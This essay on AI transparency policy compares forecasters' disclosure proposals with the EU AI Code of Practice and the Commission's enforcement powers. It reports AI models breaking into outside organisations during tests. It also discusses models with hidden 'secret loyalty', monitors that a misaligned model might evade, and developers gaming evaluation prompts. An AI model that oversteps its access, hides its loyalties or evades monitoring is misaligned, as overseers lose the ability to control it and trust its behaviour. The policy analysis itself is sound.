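The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* (2025) also calls on companies to disclose their internal capabilities and publish safety cases. Unlike the Code, it calls for each company to disclose an estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. Companies would base the estimate on staff surveys and "uplift studies", which compare how people work with and without AI. If a set of tasks takes engineers ten hours without the model and four hours with it, they do those tasks 2.5 times as fast with the model. Research as a whole would speed up less if the engineers had to wait for computing power. A company that repeated the study every few months could still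 detect an acceleration before releasing anything.

The post does not specify whether these estimates should go to the public or only to governments. It also proposes that officials and non-profits regularly interview leading researchers at the companies, which would help them judge whether an estimate was honest.

By this time, support for disclosure extended well beyond these forecasters. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* described a growing coalition of experts who favoured disclosure, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI.

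### The 2026 plan and its four options

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) makes disclosure part of an international agreement. In its main scenario, "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that nobody builds AI smarter than humans in every way until 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not expect it to happen. An earlier post on the group's blog, Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025), suggested a more modest first step in which the two countries would agree to be transparent about AI progress and to verify what happens in each other's large data centres.

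A supplement to the plan deals with transparency and starts with three requirements. Each government must be able to check how the other uses computing power without relying on trust. A model's parameters must be safe even from foreign intelligence agencies. The public must still be able to use advanced AI, because people learn more from trying a model than from reading about it. The supplement then compares four options.

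Under total research transparency, companies publish nearly all their algorithms, code and documentation. They do their research in data centres separate from those that serve customers. Parameters, some training data and a few other secrets go into a store that no human can read, including the company's own researchers. Everything else, including the reasoning that AI models write down, goes into an internal record. Anyone can request material from this record, for instance by having an AI write a report on a line of research. Everything that leaves the data centre also enters a public database. Members of the public can also rent computing power in the data centres and run experiments on half-trained models.

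Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second protects a model's parameters. A model with a trillion two-byte parameters takes up two million megabytes, so a thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to send it out. A thief who could hide stolen data in only 1 per cent of the traffic would need more than six years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts the time at decades, which implies a larger model or a smaller share of the traffic.

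In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said that this openness is for research and that serving customers is different. The supplement lets companies offer most users conversations that nobody stores, but only on models behind the frontier.

Under filtered transparency, the researchers and their computers are inside a guarded site with American and Chinese auditors. Only redacted reports, finished models going to the data centres that serve customers, and the researchers can leave. The public learns only what is not redacted from the reports.

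Algorithmic security also requires researchers and auditors to stay on site and not communicate with anyone outside, because they would remember the algorithms and probably pass them on to their governments. Only finished models leave the site, so everyone else has to trust the auditors.

The last option is to ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. Governments would enforce the ban through declarations and physical inspections, without needing to see anyone's algorithms. This option belongs to an alternative plan in which AI development stops.

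| Option | Estimated share of algorithms that leak | Can outsiders examine safety cases? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | About 67% | Yes, in detail |
| Filtered transparency | About 47% | As far as redactions allow |
| Algorithmic security | About 14% | No |
| Ban on large-scale research | No new algorithms to leak | No new safety cases to examine |

The forecasters call these percentages very rough and point out that they are not security experts, but the figures still affect their choice. Guarding a site gives up a lot of public scrutiny for a modest gain in secrecy if it reduces leaks from 67 to 47 per cent. Filtered transparency would look much better if guarding could reduce them to 20 per cent.

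Leaked algorithms would help anyone running a secret AI project. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. A cheating government might use the remaining 1.5 per cent. The forecasters accept this danger because they worry more about bad regulation. They also want the agreement to slow the invention of new algorithms, so that fewer can leak.

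### Why tell the public and not just a regulator?

An official who receives a confidential safety case needs help to judge it. The people who know the latest evidence best work for the company and have a stake in the outcome. The official could consult rival companies, which would readily point out a competitor's mistakes but would also want to avoid new rules for the whole industry. Publishing the safety case brings in experts whom the official would not have thought to ask. Kokotajlo estimated in a 2025 essay that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases and studying the models for faults.

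METR's experience gives this argument some support. METR spent months questioning AI companies for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra 2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes the process from the inside. METR had to tie each question to a specific risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the material, and when more people saw it, they raised many points that the group had missed. If a few specialists missed so much, a small team of officials reading confidential reports could easily miss things too.

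Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can tell whether an evaluator did a good job or was too friendly to the company only if it publishes its evidence as well as its verdict. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions. Companies would also benefit from publication, since they find it legally and socially difficult to share safety methods with competitors in private and learn about them mainly from published work.

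Employees could also speak more freely if safety cases were public. An engineer who thinks a secret safety case is wrong has to reveal secrets to explain why. With a public one, the engineer can criticise a particular step, and outsiders can understand the criticism. Kokotajlo's proposal that staff need no approval for such comments would matter because companies could otherwise refuse permission.

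The forecasters also see disclosure as a way to keep power from concentrating. They think that whoever controls the best AI will soon control much else, so they want many companies in many countries to have models of similar strength. Published algorithms would help companies that are behind catch up. Publication would also make it harder to train a "secret loyalty" into a model, so that it favours its maker or a politician. A regulator might miss the loyalty, or notice it and approve because it favoured the regulator's own side. If the training record were public, the regulator's opponents could find it too.

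Politicians are more likely to act on a problem that their voters know about. If only the executive branch knows about a new capability, legislators and courts can do little to check its response. Kokotajlo gives the example of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing funding. Marsh suggests a partial alternative, a small committee of Congress that could demand confidential information from AI companies. Some legislators would then be informed, but voters would still depend on what the committee could tell them.

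Total research transparency could remove some of the incentive to take risks. Many researchers want AI models to keep reasoning in words that humans can read. But a company might gain an advantage from a model that reasons in a form only machines can follow, and each company fears that a competitor will build one first. If everyone could see every company's research, no company would need to work on such a model as a precaution, and a company that built one would have to share the advantage immediately. With confidential audits, the company would keep its advantage and have a reason to persuade its auditors that the method was safe.

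### Objections and replies

Disclosure could speed up rivals. Kokotajlo answers that rivals already race about as hard as they can, and that China's government will learn what American companies are doing anyway. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Some readers replied that American companies are not as good at spying on one another as China's government is at spying on them, and that even a list of internal scores can show competitors which research is working and help them raise money. This is a fair point, but a competitor that learns a model has a certain ability still has to work out how to build one. The danger is much greater when companies publish their methods.

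Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, make a similar distinction in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026). They are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they want companies to publish information about the automation of AI research, including each company's progress. They think the leading American and Chinese companies already know most of the general science, and that the public interest outweighs commercial secrecy about automation. They would exempt the newest breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies have not matched.

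Total research transparency would make many of those breakthroughs public. Cotra, who likes the idea, concedes that it would essentially wipe out the companies' intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The forecasters consider the loss of the lead tolerable because their agreement would limit how fast either country could advance, and they want other companies to catch up. Their reply depends on the agreement lasting. If it collapsed after a few years, each side would keep everything it had learned, and no government could make the published algorithms secret again.

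Misuse is a smaller problem for the earlier proposals. Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but wants to keep the models' parameters away from terrorists. A company could monitor 10,000 researchers much more closely than it monitors millions of customers. Published algorithms are harder to control, because someone could use them to improve a freely downloadable model with few safeguards. The forecasters' plan to slow the invention of algorithms would reduce this risk, but not for methods that companies had already published.

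Secrecy also creates security risks. Marsh notes that data centres able to resist foreign spies would prevent theft but might also hide AI progress from outsiders. That could make it easier for a company to use AI to build ever better AI without anyone else noticing.

Companies might also invest less in research if they had to share the results at once. The forecasters welcome this for research on algorithms, since they want progress to slow down. The effect may be weaker than they hope, because a company can still profit from being the first to use a new method. They are more concerned about safety research, because a company that has to publish everything may avoid tests that could make its models look bad. They list this among the drawbacks of their favourite option. Outsiders could run some of the missing tests if they could rent time on the same computers, but under the 2024 proposal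 they would have no such access.

The last objection is that companies would not comply. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, liked the 2024 proposal but doubted that companies would consistently follow it in good faith, and also wanted mandatory third-party testing. Kokotajlo's 2025 version leaves less to the company's judgement because it ties disclosure to benchmark scores, though a company could put off running the benchmark. *AI 2040* relies on tracking chips and recording their use. A company hiding a forbidden training run would have to fool everyone who might analyse the public records, which is harder than fooling a few overworked auditors. But this works only once governments have an agreement and for chips they know about.

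Fist and colleagues would rely on employees and industry bodies to press companies to publish information about the science and automation of AI research, without making disclosure compulsory. They would reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management, incidents and the principles that models learn to follow. This would be easier to pass into law, but it would leave disclosure of the information most relevant to fast progress up to the companies with the most reason to withhold it.

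The forecasters expect the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose total research transparency. Cotra thinks the most likely outcome is more limited transparency based on audits by groups such as METR, and hopes that evaluators working inside the companies can provide some of the missing transparency.

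## How much of this reaches the public, and does it match what the forecasters ask?

The public receives much less information than the AI Office does. Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish shortened versions of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only under conditions that leave them a good deal of choice. Companies also publish a lot voluntarily, including some of the information about internal models that the forecasters want.

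### What the Code requires companies to publish

Measure 10.2, as hosted by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This condition determines whether a company has to publish anything and how much. The Code does not explain when publication is necessary or who decides. In practice the company decides first, and the AI Office can object.

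There is a good case that a company with a frontier model has to publish something, though it could be short. Parts of the Code depend on companies knowing something about each other's models. When a company identifies the risks of its own model, it has to consider relevant information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and competitors' publications are an obvious source. In a recital, signatories also recognise the importance of involving academics and civil society in understanding what models do. A company could still argue that publication is rarely necessary, because its own staff and outside evaluators assess the risks and the AI Office gets the full report. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* overstates the duty by saying that companies "must publish" the summaries, without the condition that publication be necessary.

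The summary of a Model Report has to include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. It can leave out how the company uses the model in its own research, what it plans for the next six months and any discovery that changes the risk landscape. These parts of the report bear most directly on the pace of progress. The measure sets no minimum content for the summary of a Framework, so a company could publish one without its forecasts of when it will reach the next risk tier. The measure does not cover incident reports or the notification to the Commission.

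Companies may also remove material that would make safeguards less effective if published, such as the exact rules of a filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses. They may also remove "sensitive commercial information" without having to weigh their own interest against the public's.

A company also need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a "similarly safe or safer" model, or a summary of its Framework if all its models qualify. This exemption mostly suits smaller or cheaper versions of existing models. Under the Code, similarity is assessed separately for each risk. The rule on six-monthly updates specifies that a model must qualify for every risk, but Measure 10.2, which covers publication, does not. A company might cite this difference to justify withholding the summary for a model that is no better than its predecessor at hacking but more helpful to someone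 building a biological weapon. That argument would be weak, because signatories have agreed to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

The measure sets no deadline either. A company that releases a model on 1 September could publish its summary in December without missing any date in the Code, and by then its staff might already be using the next model.

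### How the duty to publish became conditional

The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), written by independent experts, was much firmer. It had a separate commitment on public transparency, meant to help the public and outside researchers understand and reduce systemic risks, especially since the science of assessing them was so young. "At a minimum", companies would publish their Frameworks and their Model Reports or similar documents, such as the model cards or system cards that companies release with a new model to describe its abilities, test results and safeguards.

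The second draft also proposed deadlines as performance indicators. A company would publish a new Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and a Model Report or a summary of it within five days of releasing the model. The company could redact commercial information only if publishing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society.

Even this is weaker than what was first proposed. After the first draft, companies complained that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The objection about the Act has some merit, since Article 55 does not mention publication. The experts responded by allowing redactions and accepting system cards, which they noted companies typically published anyway.

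The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) added the condition that companies would publish information relevant to public understanding of the risks only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The experts also dropped all performance indicators from the Code, including those containing the publication deadlines.

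The final text of July 2025 again names the Framework and the Model Report but requires only summaries of them, and it keeps the condition. Publication no longer has a separate commitment and is now the second half of one otherwise about record-keeping. The final text also drops the test that weighed commercial secrets against the benefit for society.

These changes make the duty hard for outsiders to enforce. If a journalist found no document on a company's website a week after a release, that would have been good evidence under the second draft that the company had missed its target. Under the final Code, the journalist cannot tell whether the company has broken its commitment, considers publication unnecessary, is relying on the exemption or has not finished the document.

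### What companies publish, and why

OpenAI would probably not have written its Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, in this form without regulation. Most other documents of this kind are harder to credit to the Code. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out how each company handles severe risks, date from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 2024. System cards were also common before the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages on each of the third draft's safety measures from documents that leading companies had already published. Companies would probably have kept publishing such documents without the Code, if only because customers and researchers had come to expect them.

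California's SB 53 now gives companies another reason to publish. It requires large developers to post a framework on their websites explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). They would have to publish this even if they ignored Measure 10.2.

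The Code does not require companies to label the summaries they publish under Measure 10.2. A system card that describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards could therefore fulfil the measure without mentioning it, and readers would not know whether the company had published the card because of the Code or out of habit. This matters most if a company later shortens its system cards, because the AI Office can object only if the Code requires them.

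Some voluntary disclosures go well beyond Measure 10.2. Charnock and colleagues give several examples that concern internal models:

- Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, and described a large jump in the model's hacking abilities, before releasing it.
- Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with an early version, Mythos Preview. It also disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model for misaligned behaviour before using it widely inside the company.
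- OpenAI wrote that its researchers had used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. It has also described how it watches its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment.
- Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a public report on the risks of internal use.

Meta took part in the METR assessment although it has refused to sign any part of the Code, so whether a company has signed doesn't reliably predict how much it will disclose.

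Anthropic announced Mythos's abilities before release, which is close to what Kokotajlo and Ball asked for in 2024. But the company chose what to announce and when, and it could decide not to disclose the next such jump. Voluntary disclosures are also hard to compare. If one company reports how productive its staff feel and another describes a few tasks its agents perform, readers can't tell which has automated more of its research.

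### Which facts could safely be public?

Because the Code requires so little detail about internal use, Charnock and colleagues suggest 15 questions for companies to answer about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

Their questions cover any model, released or not, that a company uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining its core infrastructure. This definition suits anyone tracking the automation of AI research, because a released model may be doing much of that research. It also avoids the legal dispute over whether an unreleased model is on the market.

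For each category, the paper recommends publishing a general account and giving regulators or trusted evaluators a more detailed one. It lets companies decide exactly which details to make public until the risks of disclosure are clearer. Its reasons for secrecy differ between categories, and some are stronger than others.

Companies could publish how the capabilities of their internal models compare with those of their public ones in areas such as hacking, along with scores on a few benchmarks of AI research skills. The paper recommends more caution about publishing the share of computing power a company devotes to its internal models, because a competitor that saw this share rise sharply might rush to automate its own research. It suggests giving the figures only to regulators and to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements, or publishing a less revealing measure. For instance,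 a company could set its January figure to 100 and report a July figure of 180. This would show the trend while keeping the company's budget secret, but a competitor worried about falling behind would react to the trend anyway.

The paper proposes that companies tell regulators whether an internal model belongs to a new family, and tell the public only after a short delay, because this information could reveal a new pre-training run long before release. The AI Office already receives part of this information through the 10^25 FLOP notification, so the Code would only need to add the delayed public disclosure.

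A company gives away little by listing the tasks it uses its models for, such as writing code and generating training data, if it doesn't explain how they do them. The paper proposes sharing the details of particular workflows, and of how much the models do unsupervised, only with trusted outsiders. But the public would need to know the degree of supervision to judge how far automation has gone, and a company can express it in a single number. One of the 15 questions is what proportion of changes to the training pipeline (the software that produces new models) a human expert reviews. If a company reported 90 per cent in March and 40 per cent in June, readers would learn that people were checking much less of the work. Competitors could not copy anything from the two figures, so the company's main reason to withhold them would be embarrassment.

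The case for secrecy is strongest for some of the safety mitigations. The paper distinguishes the training methods that shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations. Companies can usually describe the training methods in public without exposing a weakness, but a detailed account of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Outside experts can find such a system's flaws without a published account if the company gives them access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But experts can do this only when a company invites them, and only for as many systems as they have time to examine.

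A company can safely publish most information about its governance, such as which uses of a model it forbids, how employees can report concerns and how often it reviews its rules. The paper recommends keeping some details confidential, such as which employees have access to the most powerful models. Like the forecasters, it warns that companies may look less hard for weaknesses if they would have to publish them.

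Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The paper favors this over adding a section to each system card, because a system card covers what went into one released model and may miss research that never leads to a release. The Code has the same weakness because it ties its main reports to releases. However, companies might rush frequent reports, and could understate their risks in them if nobody outside can check.

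For companies unwilling to answer all 15 questions, the paper picks out four that it considers useful and not too costly to answer:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

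The second and fourth would help with early warning. But the AI Futures Project wants companies to disclose an estimate of how much AI speeds up their research. None of the 15 questions covers this, so a company could answer them all in full without revealing that its research had doubled in speed.

### The forecasters' requests and the Code compared

The table lists the main subjects on which the forecasters want openness and shows what the AI Office and the public get on each. The third column assumes that the condition in Measure 10.2 is met and the company has published its summaries.

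| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What the Code makes public | What some companies publish by choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best internal capabilities | Test results around the day of release; earlier results on request | A high-level account of risk assessment results | Anthropic's results for Mythos before release; METR's report on internal models |
| AI's share of research work | A description of how the company uses the model, with no figures required | Nothing specified | Examples of tasks; Anthropic's estimate of staff productivity |
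| Safety arguments | The full case for release and the conditions under which it would fail | The safeguards in outline, but not the argument | System cards; some reports on particular risks |
| Intended model behaviour | The principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, what it should refuse and its system prompt (standing instructions) | Nothing specified | OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles |
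| Incidents | Serious incidents, with a first report due in 2 to 15 days | Nothing | OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face breach and on misalignment |
| Future plans | Forecasts for the next risk tier; an outline of development over six months | Nothing specified | Frameworks and general statements of aims |

The AI Office gets more information than the forecasters' early proposals would have made public. Kokotajlo and Ball did not want companies to explain how they had achieved a new capability, but the Code requires a company to tell the Office about a new scaling law or architecture if it materially changes the risk landscape. Those proposals also focused on what models could already do, while the Office receives forecasts with dates and a plan for the next six months. Only total research transparency, the forecasters' most radical option, would make this kind of information public.

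There is little disagreement about intended behaviour. Companies give the AI Office their model's principles, and the Code lets them do this by linking to a public page. A company that already publishes its principles would lose nothing if the Code required publication.

The Code falls short of the forecasters' requests in two ways. First, some information reaches the AI Office but not the public, such as the full safety argument and the forecasts for the next risk tier. Companies could publish much of this without writing anything new, after removing trade secrets and the details of their safeguards. Second, some information doesn't reach even the Office unless it asks. This includes any estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and reports of new capabilities when the company first observes them. The public would still lack both if companies published every Model Report in full. The Code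 would first have to require companies to measure the speed-up and report new capabilities before release.

Public and confidential reports can also be used to correct each other. Suppose a company's system card describes a model's hacking ability as limited, while the Model Report contains a score just below the next risk tier. Readers of the card have no reason to object, but the AI Office can see that the wording is too reassuring and ask the company to change it. Outside researchers might also find that the released model can do something the card rules out. They could tell the Office, which could then check how the company had tested for that ability. This works only if the card contains specific claims that researchers can test, rather than just describing the risk as "acceptable".

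The AI Office could improve public disclosure without waiting for a new version of the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with the Office's guidance. The Office could explain that publication is normally necessary for a company's most capable model, and that a summary published months after release is of little use for assessing risk. A fixed deadline, like the five days in the second draft, would have to wait for the next review of the Code, when companies would probably repeat their objection that the AI Act does not require them to publish these documents.

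## What can the AI Office compel, and did its powers arrive in time?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office supervised companies but could not force them to answer its questions. The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, require changes and impose fines. These powers came before the steep acceleration that *AI 2027* describes for 2027, but a contested case could easily last until the end of 2028.

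### From dialogue to fines

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office regards "technical compliance dialogues" as a "first tool of choice". In these talks, it discusses with a company how the company assesses and reduces risks. The Office planned to intensify the talks after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where the talks were not sufficient.

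When the Commission can only negotiate for access to a model, a company can delay. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, The Next Web reported. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that, before that agreement, OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to a model. On Mythos, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier could say only that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

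The first formal power is the request for information under Article 91. The Commission can demand the documents a company has to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether the company complies with the Act. This power covers every provider of a general-purpose model, including those that have not signed the Code. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

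The AI Office could use Article 91 to fill some gaps in the Model Report. For example, it could ask a company what share of its research code its models write, or request the results of any study of how much time the models save. It would have to tie each request to a legal duty, such as the duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model. It probably could not make a company carry out a new study.

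Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), it may do this if the company's information was insufficient or if the Scientific Panel has issued a formal alert about a systemic risk. The second route matters when time is short, because the Office does not have to wait for a company's answers to prove inadequate.

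Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour.

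Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market, so a company could stop offering a model to its European customers and still use it to build the next one. An order to reduce a risk might apply to that internal use, but the company could then dispute again whether the Act covers internal deployment.

Fines come last, under Article 101. Commentators disagree about the maximum. Christoph gives 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million for most breaches, whichever is higher, but only 1 per cent or €7.5 million for companies that refuse to provide information or access. Article 101 has no such lower tier. It sets the same ceiling of 3 per cent or €15 million for four kinds of misconduct:

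- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- ignoring a request for information, or giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer
- ignoring a measure required under Article 93
- denying the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The lower figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News, mentions fines of up to 7 per cent. That figure also comes from Article 99, which reserves it for AI practices that the Act bans.

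The difference affects whether a company has a reason to stay silent. Under Article 101, a company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million for breaking the rules, and the same maximum for refusing a request that would expose the breach. If the maximum for refusing were €100 million, silence could be cheaper. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, answering misleadingly or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", so the Commission doesn't have to prove any other breach first.

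The ceiling is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

### Testing a model from the inside

In Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission explains how it will use these powers. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

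Under Article 2, the European Commission can ask for a model's source code, its parameters and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission's evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, and they can get every level of access that the company's own employees have. With the parameters, they can train away a model's refusals and measure what it can do without them.

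The Commission's decision must specify the technical means and the deadline, and may set minimum standards for speed and capacity. The company may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. Without this rule, a company could grant access and still make testing impractical. If it allowed 1,000 runs a day, a test that needs 100,000 runs would take more than three months.

The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn which dangers the Office suspected, and could train the model to do well on those prompts without making it safer in general.

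Article 14 of the regulation covers information that companies send in real time or near real time. The Commission decides how they send it and for how long. The article gives the Commission a procedure to follow if it wants, for example, a running count of alerts from a company's monitoring system instead of a report every six months. It does not create a separate power to demand such a feed.

Under Articles 3 and 4, the Commission normally chooses experts through an open call, and may keep a standing list to avoid running a new selection each time. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. A company can object that an expert is not independent, but it cannot veto the appointment.

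Article 5 contains the regulation's fastest tool. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. A company would probably challenge such an order. It could argue that neither of the two provisions of the Act that the regulation names as its legal basis, one on arrangements for evaluations and the other on procedure for fines, lets the Commission block a model.

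In an ordinary case, the Commission opens proceedings and later sends the company its preliminary findings. Article 7 gives the company at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The 21-day minimum does not apply to requests for information, whose deadlines the Commission sets case by case. The Commission can extend a deadline if the company gives good reasons.

Under Article 6, the Commission must formally close a case if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can reopen the case if the company gave it misleading information or broke its commitments, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. A company that settles a case about one generation of a model could therefore face it again if the model becomes much more capable.

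### The requests of August and October 2026

The Commission was in informal talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July 2026, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies' models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to do so.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that week that the requests required some developers of the most advanced models to describe how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked them what access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

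Later reports do not clearly separate these two groups. An AFP story in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), says the Commission asked more than 30 companies mostly about safety and copyright, and the October Reuters report says it asked that many about safety and security first. Euractiv's version is more precise and fits the law better, since only providers of models with systemic risk have the extra safety duties. Therefore, probably far fewer than 30 companies had to answer detailed safety questions in August.

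The Commission did not name any recipients until October, when Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that it had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both American companies over the break-ins. Constantin, summarising that report, adds that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

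These could all be reports of the August requests, with the names added later. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the same subjects as in August: security, external evaluation and monitoring. Inside IT presents the names as a detail missing from the earlier announcement. But in August, Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. That description would fit OpenAI and Anthropic well.

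News from November and December makes a second round of requests more likely. Uuk relays a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The August coverage mentions no such questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the break-ins to October. The Commission probably sent general questions in August and specific ones about the incidents in October. It is unclear whether the two companies were among the August recipients.

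By early December, the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, therefore, there was no formal case under Article 101, although several headlines had already used the word "investigation".

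The case would not be easy to make. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act covers such testing. The break-ins that OpenAI disclosed also happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines, and a company might object to a fine for conduct from that period. The Commission would have a stronger case over failings that continued after 2 August, or over misleading answers to its requests. The regulation allows a fine within five years of the conduct, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

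The EU faces political pressure both for and against enforcement. The Future Society, two other organisations, and several researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote an open letter, summarised by Uuk, urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and withdrawals where necessary. But the US president threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, according to The Next Web. Fining an American AI company could prompt a similar threat.

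### How long a case could take

The Commission has never completed a case under Article 101. The closest comparison is the Digital Services Act (DSA), under which it also investigates and fines large technology companies directly.

The Commission opened its first DSA case, against the social media platform X, on 18 December 2023. It sent preliminary findings on 12 July 2024, almost seven months later, and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. That decision covered only some of its concerns about X. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 enforcement actions by the Commission under the DSA between May and the autumn of 2025, before it had issued any fines under the law.

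If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI on 18 December 2026 and moves at the same pace, it will send preliminary findings in mid-July 2027 and impose a fine in early December 2028, almost two and a half years after the break-in. OpenAI could then go to court.

Two years is a rough estimate from one case. An AI case might go faster because OpenAI has already published a detailed account of what happened, or it might go more slowly because nobody has tested the Act's research exemption in court and the Commission has no earlier decisions to follow.

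Settlements can be much quicker. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid users to watch videos. The Commission gave the company 24 hours to provide its risk assessment. On 22 April it opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards as an interim measure, and TikTok suspended them two days later. TikTok then promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August, three and a half months after opening proceedings.

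The AI Office has similar tools in Article 93 and in the new rules on interim measures. But TikTok gave up only a minor feature in a few countries, whereas an AI company forced to withdraw its best model from the EU would lose much more, so it would have more reason to fight.

### The powers and the forecasts

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company is improving its algorithms 50 per cent faster by early 2026 than it could without AI. In March 2027 it has an AI that can do the work of the best human programmers, faster and more cheaply. By August the same is true of AI research as a whole, and by the end of the year AI is far beyond human ability. The Commission's powers would have come after the first, modest acceleration but seven months before AI could do the work of the best programmers.

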